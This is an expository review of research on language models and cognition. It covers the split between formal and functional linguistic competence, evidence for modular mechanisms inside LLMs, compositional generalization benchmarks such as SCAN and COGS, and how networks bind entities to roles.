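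### The four functional domains

For functional competence, Mahowald and colleagues take four domains in turn and ask how people's brains handle each and how well models did.

| Domain | In people | In models up to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | Multiple demand network | Good with small numbers, unreliable with large ones and with unfamiliar kinds of problem |
| World knowledge | Can survive severe language loss; semantic dementia damages it | Broad, but with false statements and answers that changed with the wording |
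| Situation tracking | Default network, which also follows stories without words | Some ability to update, with errors people rarely make |
| Social reasoning | Theory of mind network, with or without language | Strong on metaphor, weaker on sarcasm and jokes, disputed on false beliefs |

World knowledge shows most clearly why models learn unevenly from text. People rarely write down what everyone knows, so common sense is under-represented in the training data. Models easily learn the facts that people do write down, but these facts are hard to revise. A person can learn from one sentence that a country has a new president. To change the same fact in a trained model, an engineer has to find and edit the parameters that encode it. The edit should also record that the previous president is now a former one, and leave most other facts unchanged.

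The social results were mixed even within one kind of task. Models trained with human feedback interpreted metaphors and polite lies almost as well as people, but did much worse on sarcasm and completing jokes. This makes a single verdict on "social reasoning" doubtful. Mahowald and colleagues suggest that the language network itself might support the easier tasks in people, which could explain the pattern, but they leave the question open.

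### What follows for machines

Mahowald and colleagues conclude only that the prediction objective "alone appears insufficient" for functional competence. They add that a model that learned only from language could, in principle, acquire much of functional competence, because texts contain a vast amount of information about the world and language helps children to think. Babies learn new categories more easily when they hear a name for them, and children who get access to language late also develop social reasoning late.

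Mahowald et al. then suggest that models which master language use would, like the brain, need or benefit from separate mechanisms for the two kinds of competence. Engineers could build in this separation, for example by connecting a language model to a calculator or a planner, which they call architectural modularity. In emergent modularity, specialised parts form during training without anyone designing them. Mahowald et al. call the need for separate mechanisms a "speculation" in one place, but a page later they write that models "will need to be modular". When they ask whether a system without this structure could have both competences, they answer "In theory, yes".

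The brain evidence shows that adults use different mechanisms for language and for reasoning, but it doesn't settle how a machine has to work. It doesn't show which kind of learning produced those mechanisms, and a single training objective might produce several mechanisms in one network. The claim that prediction is insufficient therefore has to rest on how models perform. Separate mechanisms would not guarantee success either, since a model could have distinct parts for reasoning and still reason badly.

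An early critique, *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023), objects to relying on evidence from adult brains. Abilities that occupy separate areas in an adult may still have developed together, and language may regulate thought in ways that tests of patients with aphasia don't measure. This objection is compatible with what Mahowald and colleagues say about children, but it weakens any inference from the adult brain to how a learner should be trained. *Large Language Models* (2023) finds the distinction between formal and functional competence useful whether or not one accepts the neuroscience behind it. This seems correct for scoring models, because a benchmark can separate grammar from reasoning without assuming where in the brain either happens.

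### Looking for the division inside models

Mahowald and colleagues left open the empirical question of whether trained models contain such a division. AlKhamissi and colleagues applied the test that finds the language network in people to LLMs. They selected the units whose activity differed most between sentences and lists of non-words. These units predicted human brain activity better than randomly chosen units, and setting them to zero damaged the model's language. Attempts to find reasoning units in the same way gave mixed results.

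Mahowald and colleagues had already noted that researchers can map a model's internal representations onto activity in the human language network well enough to predict the network's responses to new sentences. This suggests that the two encode some of the same information, but it doesn't show that a model has a separate part for language.

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, doubted that the units AlKhamissi and colleagues had selected were a language network. Some units in an LLM have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and a method that looks for large differences tends to pick them. Setting these units to zero can break a model regardless of their function, because the rest of the network never receives such values in normal use.

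They looked instead for circuits. A circuit is a small part of the network that is enough, by itself, to perform a task. Take the prompt "The keys on the cabinet", which should lead to "are". The researchers also ran the model on "The key on the cabinet" and saved its internal activations. They then returned to the first prompt, but replaced everything outside the proposed circuit with the saved values. If the model still preferred "are", the circuit carried the information that mattered. They scored this as

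F = (m_C − m_∅) / (m − m_∅),

where m measures how strongly the intact model prefers the right answer, m_C is the same measure when only the circuit receives the original information, and m_∅ is its value when the whole model receives the altered prompt. An F of 1 means that the circuit preserves the full preference. They accepted the smallest circuit that reached 0.85.

They did this for five formal and five functional tasks in five base models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The formal tasks included agreement and the plurals of invented words. The functional tasks included recalling a capital city and tracking which box holds which object. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of connections in both by the number in either. The median overlap was 0.15 between two formal tasks, 0.11 between two functional tasks, and 0.11 between a formal and a functional task. If the models had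 one language network like the brain's, the formal tasks should have overlapped far more with each other.

Hanna and colleagues did find some division between formal and functional tasks with a different measure, in which they ran the circuit for one task on another task and calculated F again. The median was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks, but only 0.01 to 0.05 between formal and functional tasks. When they grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, all the formal tasks formed their own group. They consider this measure fair because it gives more weight to the connections that matter most. But the division is still faint, since a typical formal circuit recovers only about a tenth of the performance on another formal task.

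Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, found a much sharper division. Evelina Fedorenko, an author of the 2024 paper, is one of them. They tested six instruction-tuned models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks and divided functional competence into formal, physical and social reasoning. Each task consists of pairs of problems that differ slightly and have different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For every neuron i, they estimated its importance to the task as

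(zᵢ − zᵢ′) · ∂L/∂zᵢ,

where zᵢ and zᵢ′ are its activations on the two versions and L measures the preference for the right answer. A neuron scores highly only if it responds to the difference and its response affects the output.

For each task they kept the top 0.1% of neurons. On average, two tasks from the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons, while two from different domains shared 3.0%. Grouping the tasks by these overlaps alone largely recovered the four domains. They also replaced the activations of neurons important for one task while the model worked on another. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points when both tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains. The language neurons were the most selective. Replacing their activations lowered accuracy by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by less than half a point on tasks from other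 domains.

They then switched off larger sets of neurons in one model and asked it why a rubber band left in a hot car behaves differently from one kept at room temperature. The model made grammatical mistakes but got the physics right when its language neurons were off, and it wrote well-formed sentences with wrong conclusions when its physical reasoning neurons were off. This is only one example, but it closely resembles the contrast between aphasia and semantic dementia.

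The two studies probably differ partly because they compared different amounts of the network. When Han and colleagues kept the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1%, the overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them, so the division nearly disappeared. The most important neurons are specialised, but they work alongside many others that serve several purposes. Hanna and colleagues likewise found that the multi-layer perceptrons, which transform each position separately, belonged to every circuit.

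The choice of tasks also matters. Three of Han and colleagues' eight language tasks are versions of the same agreement rule, as in "this hat" and "these hats", and nine of the 20 formal reasoning tasks are arithmetic. Tasks this similar should share neurons. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports such sharing within grammar. Similarity between tasks can't fully explain Han and colleagues' later result, since arithmetic and computer code also shared many more neurons with each other than with physical reasoning. But the effect was weakest for social reasoning, where the intervention result by itself was not statistically significant.

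Results from disabling units can also depend on the method. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) looked for units specific to Chinese or English in 17 models. Disabling the Chinese units hurt Chinese more than English in every model, but only five showed a clear effect in both directions, and the results changed with how importance was defined. Han and colleagues found the same pattern with three ways of disabling neurons, so their result is more secure than most.

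If the finding holds, it supports the prediction that models with both kinds of competence would develop separate mechanisms. In GPT-2, which handled the language tasks but failed nearly all the reasoning tasks, Han and colleagues found only the split between language and everything else. They suggest that specialisation keeps computations from interfering with each other. Specialisation might also save energy in the brain, but nothing in a model's training rewards using fewer neurons.

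This does not show that the division makes models capable, because GPT-2 is hundreds of times smaller than the other models, so size, skill and specialisation all differ at once. To show that the division is necessary, researchers would need to prevent it from forming in a large model and see whether reasoning suffers. In 2026, AlKhamissi and colleagues did roughly the opposite by building brain-like specialisation into a model. Han and colleagues report that this preserved reasoning performance and made the model easier to interpret and steer. That is a practical benefit, but a weaker one than was hoped for in the 2024 paper. Because the other models developed the division without being designed to, the brain evidence gives engineers little reason to think they must build the modules in.

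### Which models the claim is about

Han and colleagues attribute the division to training on next-token prediction, but all six of their large models had also been instruction-tuned. They cite earlier work in which tuning left circuits mostly intact, so prediction may well have produced most of the structure. They did not test this by comparing the models before and after tuning.

The original claim has the same difficulty. Mahowald and colleagues title their section on functional competence "Non-augmented LLMs fall short". An augmented model usually means one with outside tools or modules, but elsewhere they also treat fine-tuning and training on human feedback as additions that go beyond prediction. The results they review under this heading include models trained on human feedback, and it is unclear whether these count as augmented. If they do, their failures provide little evidence about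 prediction alone. If they don't, their successes are evidence against the heading's claim.

With closed models such as GPT-4, outsiders can't tell which part of the training produced an ability. Mahowald et al. were aware of this problem, as their remark about theory of mind shows. They point out that grammar, by contrast, appears in models that have only learned to predict words, and they recommend studying models whose data and training are public.

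Base models provide the more direct test. The five that Hanna and colleagues tested named a country's capital correctly 93% to 97% of the time, and their accuracy on the box task ranged from 42% to 99%. Fairly small models can evidently learn some functional skills from prediction, but these tasks are easy. In the box task, nothing moves, so the model only has to find the earlier sentence that mentions the right box.

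Reasoning models differ much more from the models that Mahowald et al. originally discussed. Their success fits the claim that training on prediction alone was not enough, but it also fits the view that pretraining supplied most of the ability and reinforcement learning taught the models to use it.

### Later positions

In 2025 Mahowald returned to the subject with the linguist Richard Futrell, paying more attention to what linguists can learn from language models. Futrell and Mahowald regard the models as evidence that a learner can acquire much of grammar from use, without built-in rules, but not as a complete theory of language. They disagree with linguists who dismiss the models as irrelevant to human language and with engineers who think the models have made linguistic theory obsolete.

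Futrell and Mahowald document how few people expected language models to succeed with grammar. Among the sceptics they quote are Tenenbaum and colleagues, who in 2011 cited a strong consensus that "symbols and structures are essential for thought". The models' success doesn't refute that claim, which is about thought, but it does make confident predictions about what statistical learners will never do seem less reliable. Futrell and Mahowald still distinguish form from function, and they cite the comparative sentence as a case where models may master a form without understanding what it implies.

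Other replies use LLMs to question whether language and thought are separate in people. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Human Reasoning* describes two traditional views, that language is at least partly the medium of thought and that it is a channel for communicating thoughts that exist without it. The brain evidence favours the second view, but *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) argues that it is too narrow. LLMs begin without pragmatic inference, the ability to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words, and acquire it by learning language from text. Many researchers had considered this ability a prerequisite for learning language.

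*Language and Thought* (2025) makes a similar case more cautiously. LLMs show how strong powers of inference can arise from language alone, which makes it more plausible that language encodes many of the abstractions people reason with. But people probably learn to divide the world into objects, agents and causes without language, so the success of LLMs tells us much less about what language does for human minds than about what it could do for a mind.

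## Recombining familiar parts in new ways

Most of the evidence that language models have learned grammar concerns which sentences are well formed. An older question is whether a neural network can work out the meaning of a new sentence from its parts. *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, by Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), makes the best-known argument that it cannot. The paper attacks connectionism, the view that neural networks are good models of the mind.

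### The argument from systematicity

Suppose someone learned English from an enormous phrase book. They might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, because they can learn each entry without the others. Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that native speakers who can say one can always say the other, and that thought is systematic in the same way. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn expect the same of animals, since it would be strange if an animal could learn to choose a picture where the square is larger than the triangle, but never one where the triangle is larger.

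Symbol systems easily explain why someone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "The girl loves John". If "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases, and a sentence can consist of a noun phrase, a verb and another noun phrase, then the same rule and the same words produce both sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that thoughts have parts too, and that mental processes respond to how the parts are arranged. For example, a single rule leads from "P and Q" to "P", whatever P and Q are. In the networks they discuss, the node for "P and Q" has no parts. Training can link it to the node for "P" without linking the separate node for "P and Q and R" to "P", so a network could easily draw one inference and not the other.

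Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that some networks happen to be systematic, but say that a theory must also explain why all minds are. The only mechanism they know of that would explain this is a symbol system. A network could implement one, as a computer's circuits do, but it would then explain how the brain runs the system, not how thought works. *Systematicity redux* presents the challenge as a dilemma: connectionism either can't explain systematicity, and so fails as a theory of the mind, or explains it by implementing a language of thought, and so offers no alternative to one.

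Critics dispute several steps of the argument. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, reject the assumption that connectionists do without structured representations, since many had tried to build them into networks. Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, objects that the argument would also rule out networks that implement symbol systems, which everyone agrees can be systematic.

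Chalmers traces the mistake to Fodor and Pylyshyn's example network, in which each concept has its own node. There, "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" activate the same nodes. If a concept is instead a pattern across many nodes, the pattern can change with the concept's role, so the two sentences produce different patterns. Fodor and Pylyshyn had anticipated part of this reply. If "John who loves" and "John who is loved" are two unrelated features, nothing explains why a mind that has one also has the other. The patterns therefore have to differ by role but still share something. How this happens in trained networks is a question about their internal mechanisms.

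Other critics deny that thought is as systematic as the argument requires. Fodor and Pylyshyn were unsure how systematic natural languages are, and treated idioms such as "kick the bucket" as exceptions. But few people would deny that human thought is largely systematic, and any theory of the mind has to explain at least that.

The argument gives good reason to think that neural networks aren't guaranteed to be systematic, but it doesn't show that they can't learn to be. A training procedure that reliably produced systematic networks would be a candidate for the mechanism Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for, and researchers can test whether such a procedure exists.

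### SCAN

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, the test that most later work builds on. It consists of 20,910 commands in simplified English, each paired with a sequence of actions. "Jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP, "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP, and "jump around right" becomes a right turn and a jump, repeated four times. The rules are simple. To translate "x twice", for instance, one translates x and writes the result twice.

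They trained recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time and were then the standard design for machine translation. The networks learned from some of the commands and had to translate the rest. Their accuracy depended on how Lake and Baroni divided the commands.

| Split | Seen in training | Tested on | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80% of commands | The other 20% | 99.8% |
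| Length | Commands needing up to 22 actions | Commands needing 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| New verb, "turn left" | "Turn left" alone, and all commands without it | "Turn left" in longer commands | 90.3% |
| New verb, "jump" | "Jump" alone, and all commands without it | "Jump" in longer commands | 1.2% |

The random split shows that the networks could generalise. With only 4% of the commands in training, one of them translated about 93% of the rest correctly. But these test commands were new combinations of parts that had often appeared together in training.

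"Turn left" and "jump" play similar roles in the rules, so a learner that had the rules should do equally well on both. The network did better on "turn left" because of its training data. It saw the action LTURN in many contexts, including the translations of commands like "walk left", but saw JUMP only as the translation of "jump" by itself. In the network's internal representations, the vector for "run" was close to the vector for "look", with a cosine similarity of 0.73, but the vector for "jump" had a similarity of at most 0.15 with any other. What the network had learned about running and looking twice therefore did not carry over to jumping.

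The network may have had no evidence that "jump" behaves like the other verbs, so Lake and Baroni added longer commands with "jump" to the training data. Accuracy was 38.3% after eight different examples and 88.4% after 32, so the network was learning, but gradually, while a person would probably need no examples. Oddly, one network that did well on "turn left" could translate "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

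In the length split, part of the problem was that the networks ended their output too early. When Lake and Baroni prevented this, the best result rose from 20.8% to 60.2%. They found a similar weakness in English-to-French translation. After training on 1,000 repetitions of "I am daxy" with its translation, a network correctly translated only one of eight other sentences containing "daxy". It correctly translated all eight when the word was "tired", which appeared in 80 different constructions in the training data.

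Other researchers soon questioned the test and improved the results. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN doesn't necessarily require strong generalisation. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes a follow-up that used new splits of the data to test whether networks could combine words they had already learned well into phrases such as "jump around right". The networks showed considerably more evidence of systematic generalisation, though the researchers still concluded that they did not learn compositionally. Convolutional networks also did better than recurrent ones, but their errors were unsystematic. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) substantially improved recurrent networks by handling the two separately. The first SCAN results are therefore evidence about particular networks trained from scratch on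 a tiny language, but only weak evidence about neural networks in general.

### COGS and new sentence structures

Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, brought the test closer to English and included transformers. A model has to turn a sentence into a logical formula. "A cat smiled" becomes

cat(x₁) AND smile.agent(x₂, x₁),

which means that there is a cat, x₁, and an act of smiling, x₂, whose agent is the cat. The training set of 24,155 examples has deliberate gaps. For example, "hedgehog" occurs only as a subject in training, and the test includes sentences such as "The baby liked the hedgehog". There are 21 kinds of gap, with 1,000 test sentences for each.

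All the models scored between 96% and 99% on new sentences of the familiar kinds. On sentences with combinations left out of the training data, the transformer averaged 35% and the two recurrent networks 32% and 16%. The models were small, with about ten million parameters, and were trained only on COGS.

Most of the gaps, including the one for "hedgehog", are lexical: the model must handle a known word in a known structure where it has never seen that word. Three are structural. In one, phrases like "the cake on the plate" are always objects in training but subjects in the test, as in "The cake on the table burned". The other two require deeper nesting than the training sentences contain, such as "Emma said that Noah knew that Lucas saw that the cat danced". The models scored zero or almost zero on all three. Making the transformer five times larger did not help. Training on 100 examples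 of each new word instead of one improved the lexical results, but this remedy doesn't apply to new structures.

It is debatable how much of this failure concerns meaning. *ReCOGS* (2023) identifies three details of the formulas that strongly affect scores but have nothing to do with what the sentences mean. Kim and Linzen had checked one such detail, the numbering of the variables. Of the errors on deeper nesting, only 0.5% had the right structure but the wrong numbers, while in 90.3% the model stopped too early, as in SCAN's length split. So the numbering explains few of these errors, but other details of the notation could matter more.

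*Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) argues that the lexical cases amount to filling in fixed templates, and that the structural cases are the better test because people can understand new structures from limited experience. On this view, a later improvement on structural cases is stronger evidence of compositional generalization than one on lexical cases.

### Better settings and better prompts

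In 2021, Róbert Csordás, Kazuki Irie and Jürgen Schmidhuber showed that researchers had underestimated ordinary transformers. Changing basic settings, such as how the network encodes word positions and when training stops, raised accuracy on COGS from 35% to 81%. On a version of SCAN's length split with a slightly higher limit of 26 actions, accuracy reached 100%. Researchers had overlooked these settings because changing them made little difference on ordinary test sets.

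This is strong evidence that the earlier scores did not reflect limits of the architecture. But 18 of the 21 kinds of generalization that COGS tests are lexical, so a model that solved all of those and none of the structural ones would score about 86%. Accuracy could therefore rise to 81% without any progress on new structures.

A second reply used large pretrained models without training them on SCAN. In 2022, Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google introduced least-to-most prompting. The prompt first shows the model how to break a command into simpler ones. The model then translates the simplest command, adds the answer to its input, and uses that answer to translate the next command. With 14 examples, an OpenAI model got 99.7% of the length split right, compared with about 16% with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting.

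Memorised answers can't easily explain the gap between 16% and 99.7%, because they would have helped with both prompts. The model may still have seen SCAN in training, since it had been public for years. The more serious limitation is that people used the examples to show the model how to break the problem down. The model could apply rules to the parts and combine the results, but it didn't have to discover this method.

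### Training on a stream of small grammars

Lake and Baroni suggested in their first paper that a network might learn to look for rules if it were trained on many tasks with similar rules. In 2023 they published a test of this idea in *Nature*, calling the method meta-learning for compositionality.

Training consists of many short episodes, each with a small artificial grammar that a program generates at random. In one grammar, "dax" might mean a red circle and "fep" might mean "do the previous thing three times", so "dax fep" means three red circles. The network receives some example instructions with their results and one new instruction, all as a single input. It answers, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the target answer more likely. In the next episode, the same words have different meanings.

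The network therefore gains nothing by memorising what "dax" means, and has to work out the meanings in each episode from the examples and combine them. After training the network on about 100,000 grammars, Lake and Baroni froze its weights and tested it on a grammar it had never seen. The network was a standard transformer with about 1.4 million parameters, so any improvement came from the training.

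Lake and Baroni gave the same test to 25 people, who answered 80.7% of the questions according to the rules, compared with 82.4% for the network. GPT-4's score depended on the form of the prompt and reached 58% at best, though the model dates from 2023. The network also made some of the mistakes that people make, such as translating word by word and ignoring what the function words do. Lake and Baroni had deliberately included such mistakes in about a fifth of the training answers, which makes this similarity less impressive.

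They also adapted the procedure to SCAN and COGS by shuffling the meanings of words between episodes. Error rates on the lexical tests fell to 1% or less, but the network still got everything wrong on SCAN's length split and the three structural tests in COGS. Transformers can therefore learn the kind of systematicity in "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John". This training taught the network to use new words in structures it knew, but not to handle longer sequences or new structures.

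A defender of Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that the designers put the rules into the training instead of the network. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, describe the 2023 work roughly this way, as building compositionality into the curriculum. They find it more interesting if a network acquires the ability without training designed for that purpose.

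Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, provide evidence that this can happen. They distinguish in-weight learning, in which training changes the weights, from in-context learning, in which a network with fixed weights works out a task from examples in its input. In their main test of composition, each coloured animal has a position on a grid. Its colour determines one coordinate and the kind of animal determines the other, so someone who knows where other blue animals and other alligators go can work out where the blue alligator goes. The learner sees nine of the 25 combinations and has to place the other 16.

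A transformer trained in the ordinary way learned the nine examples and failed on the rest. After training on many tasks of this type, it used the examples in its input to place almost all of the new combinations correctly. People had generalised more often when the examples were grouped by colour or animal (47 of 58 participants) than when they came in random order (36 of 60). The network also did better with grouped examples, because its earlier tasks had used them.

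GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 also did well on this task without special training, and did better with grouped examples. Russin and colleagues attribute this to large-scale prediction of text. Varied text may work like Lake and Baroni's stream of grammars, since names, roles and invented terms change between documents and a model has to learn them from context to predict well. GPT-3.5 had also gone through post-training, so its result alone doesn't show that prediction is enough. Both models did much worse when Russin and colleagues rotated the grid so that colour and animal each affected both coordinates, so the ability seems to depend on how simply the parts combine.

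### Tests for models trained on the web

Kim and Linzen knew what their models had seen, so they could be sure that the word "hedgehog" had never appeared as an object in training. A model trained on text from the web has certainly seen hedgehogs as objects and cakes on plates as subjects, and perhaps the test itself. It may therefore succeed by recall, or by generalising from much closer examples than the test was designed to allow. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, consider SCAN and COGS a poor fit for pretrained models for this reason.

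Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, call the problem combination leakage and try to avoid it by showing the model every combination. Their task turns a string of four letters into a 4 × 4 grid of dots and stars. Each letter has two possible values, which gives 16 strings, and determines four of the grid's 16 cells. The model sees all 16 strings with their grids and writes a program that reproduces the grids.

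A program that uses the structure needs to store only which four cells each value of each letter produces. Xu and colleagues count the stored letters and cells. The shortest table has 4 × 2 × (1 + 4) = 40 entries, while a table that lists every string with its whole grid has 16 × (4 + 16) = 320. They score a program as

C = 100 · (320 − L) / (320 − 40),

where L is the size of its table plus 20 for every example it gets wrong, kept between 40 and 320. A score of 100 means that the program fully exploits the structure, and 0 means that it does no better than a list.

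When each letter controlled one row of the grid, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 95.7 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92.9. When each letter controlled a column, they scored 27.3 and 30.4, and when each letter controlled four random cells, they scored 0.7 and 10.0. The structure is equally compositional in all three cases, so the models' ability to find it depended heavily on the layout. Rows are probably easiest because a grid written as text runs row by row.

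o3-mini's programs for the random layout were almost always correct, but they essentially listed the examples. With only 16 cases, a competent programmer might do the same, so a low score doesn't prove that a model can't find the structure. The method also gives up the original question of how a learner handles a combination it hasn't seen. And the models date from 2024 and early 2025, so these scores may not hold for current ones.

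Training new models from scratch avoids leakage completely. *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* (Qi, Ye and Bian, 2026) does this, but argues that the usual tasks are too easy in other ways. SCAN commands specify which actions to take and in what order, and "twice" does the same thing to every verb. Many tests also treat handling longer sequences as the main sign of systematicity, although a learner can generalise systematically at familiar lengths.

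Qi and colleagues trained seven transformers on 30 million examples of their own task, TranSGrid. In each problem, a model sees two 6 × 6 boards of digits and has to find a series of moves that turns the first into the second. The moves shift rows and columns or rotate small blocks, so later moves can undo or hide the effects of earlier ones. The largest model solved 79.6% of an ordinary test set, but only 55.3% of problems built to include such interactions and 15.8% of the hardest third. The gap persisted when the series of moves was of a length the models had seen in training. It nearly disappeared when the researchers limited the interactions or supplied all the moves except the last.

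This supports the criticism that a high score on a SCAN-like task covers only part of what people mean by recombining skills. However, finding moves that lead to a given board also requires search, and these models had to write their answer without intermediate steps, so some of their failures may be failures to search. The largest model had 88 million parameters, so the results are also weak evidence about what LLMs can do.

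Dhar and colleagues compare pretrained models' answers with the information in their internal activations. Their tests use adjective-noun pairs (a red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal) or compound words (a trenchcoat is a coat, but a turncoat isn't). They tested 12 open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, including base, instruction-tuned and larger versions.

The models' answers varied widely, and neither size nor instruction tuning helped consistently. On one test, instruction tuning lowered a small Llama 2 model's score from 78.0 to 18.0. On the test with the small elephant, five models scored exactly 33.3, which is what a model would get on a balanced test by always giving the same answer. The internal representations were much more stable. Probes trained on them distinguished right inferences from wrong ones better than chance in every model family.

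Laubrock similarly found that a model's activations can contain information about negation that is missing from its answers, but here post-training often made the answers worse. Poor answers are therefore weak evidence that a model lacks compositional representations. The probes are also weak evidence that it has them in a usable form, because Dhar and colleagues did not test whether the models use this information when they answer.

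### Learning logical rules

Another way to avoid leakage is to give an invented word a meaning that the learner has to work out during the test. Loo and colleagues used an experiment that Steven Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Noah Goodman had published in 2016. People saw small sets of shapes and had to say which ones were "wudsy". After each set they saw the correct answers, so they could gradually work out the rule. Some of the 112 rules needed only "and", "or" and "not", such as "blue or small, but not both". Others concerned relations between objects in the set, such as "the same colour as another object". Loo and colleagues gave LLMs the same sets as text.

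The best models did about as well as people. In the last quarter of each list, GPT-4 was right 98.7% of the time on the simpler rules, compared with 93.2% for people. On the relational rules, it was right 73.7% of the time, compared with 79.2% for people. Gemma-7B, a small open model trained to continue text, scored 84.0% over all the rules, slightly above the human average of 83.5%. These results count against the view that learning to predict text gives a model no ability to combine logical concepts.

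A model can be highly accurate without having found the rule. When Loo and colleagues asked GPT-4 to state its rules, the rules it gave matched its own answers about 96% of the time, so it probably didn't invent them afterwards. Its final version was equivalent to the correct rule in 44% of cases for the simpler rules, but never for the relational ones. When the rule was "the only blue object", for example, GPT-4 proposed "small blue rectangle or triangle", replacing a relation between objects with a list of features that happened to fit most examples. People may do something similar, but nobody has reliable reports of the rules people use.

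Loo and colleagues then fine-tuned Gemma-7B on people's answers and tested it on new lists of examples. It accounted for 84.8% of the variance in human responses, more than the best earlier model, a Bayesian one with built-in logical operators. A version trained on the correct answers was more accurate but accounted for only 57.6%, so learning the rules does not by itself explain the close match. The fine-tuned model still failed on some rules that people learned, including "the same colour as another object".

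To test whether the model had merely learned how people respond to each particular rule, they repeated the fine-tuning without 20 of the rules. The model predicted human answers to those 20 rules just as well. The other rules contained most of what it needed, since they used the same concepts in other combinations. The result was very different for a concept that none of the 112 rules contained. Fine-tuning on a rule about the minority colour in a set barely helped the model predict answers to a rule about the majority colour.

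Loo and colleagues suggest that LLMs could offer a new theory of how people reason instead of implementing the symbolic one, which would avoid Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma. Their best evidence is that the LLM learns different rules from the Bayesian model and predicts people's behavior better. However, two systems can give different answers and still both manipulate symbols, so researchers would need to look at what the networks do internally to tell whether they offer a new theory or implement the symbolic one.

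## How networks bind items to roles

"Mary loves John" and "John loves Mary" contain the same words, so a network that added up the word vectors in each sentence would represent both identically. To tell them apart, it has to record who loves and who is loved. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem, and it arises whenever a text mentions two things of the same kind. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) uses a passage in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. A model's weights can store the fact that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, but only the passage says that Bob lives there, so the model has to represent the link between Bob and Thailand somewhere in its activations.

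### Multiplying items by roles

Paul Smolensky proposed a solution in 1987, tensor product representations. Each item, or filler, has a vector, and so does each role. To put a filler f in a role r, one multiplies every number in f by every number in r, which gives a matrix. The representation of the whole structure is the sum of these matrices:

T = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

Suppose the vector for Mary is (1, 2) and the vector for John is (3, 1), while the role of lover is (1, 1) and the role of loved is (1, −1). Mary as lover is then a matrix with the rows (1, 1) and (2, 2), and John as loved is a matrix with the rows (3, −3) and (1, −1). The table compares the sums for the two sentences, leaving out the verb because it is the same in both.

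| Sentence | Sum of the word vectors | Sum of the products |
|---|---|---|
| Mary loves John | (4, 3) | rows (4, −2) and (3, 1) |
| John loves Mary | (4, 3) | rows (4, 2) and (3, −1) |

To find the lover, one multiplies the matrix by a vector u whose dot product is 1 with the lover role and 0 with the loved role. Here u is (½, ½). For the first sentence, the top row gives 4 · ½ − 2 · ½ = 1 and the bottom row gives 3 · ½ + 1 · ½ = 2. The result, (1, 2), is Mary. Multiplying by (½, −½) instead gives (3, 1), which is John. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) states the general rule that T uⱼ = fⱼ if rᵢ · uⱼ is 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise. Such vectors exist if no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. With two-dimensional role vectors, this limits exact retrieval to two roles.

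Mary's vector is the same in both sentences, and any filler can take any role, including one it has never had before. Fodor and Pylyshyn said this was missing from networks in which "John who loves" and "John who is loved" are unrelated features. But no single number in the matrix stands for Mary, so someone who inspected the numbers one at a time would not notice the structure.

In 1990, Smolensky doubted that the learning rules of the time were powerful enough for networks to learn such representations on their own, as he and his co-authors recall in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026).

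### Changing an activation to test a hypothesis

Probes can't show that a network uses the information they detect, so researchers replace an internal vector, let the computation continue, and check whether the answer changes as their hypothesis predicts. Hanna and colleagues used such interventions to test their circuits.

Feng and Steinhardt hypothesized that the model gives Alice and France one abstract tag and Bob and Thailand another, and that it answers a question about Bob by retrieving the country with the same tag as Bob. They call these tags binding IDs and tested for them mainly in LLaMA 30B, a model from 2023.

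They first replaced the vectors at "France" with those of a country from another passage. The model then gave the new country's capital for Alice but still answered "Bangkok" for Bob. Next, they altered the encoding of word positions to effectively swap the positions of the two names, and the answers hardly changed.

The main test assumes that the model adds the tag to the item. If a is a country and k is the number of its pair, the vector would be

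Γ(a, k) = f(a) + b(k),

with a similar formula for names. By averaging over many passages, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the second tag and the first. Adding this difference at the first country and subtracting it at the second should exchange the tags and leave the countries as they were.

| Change to the activations | Accuracy for the first person | Accuracy for the second person |
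|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Exchange the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Exchange the names' tags | 0% | 1% |
| Exchange both | 97% | 99% |

The last row is the most convincing because making two changes would not have repaired the model if the changes had simply damaged it. Changes of the same kind with random vectors had almost no effect.

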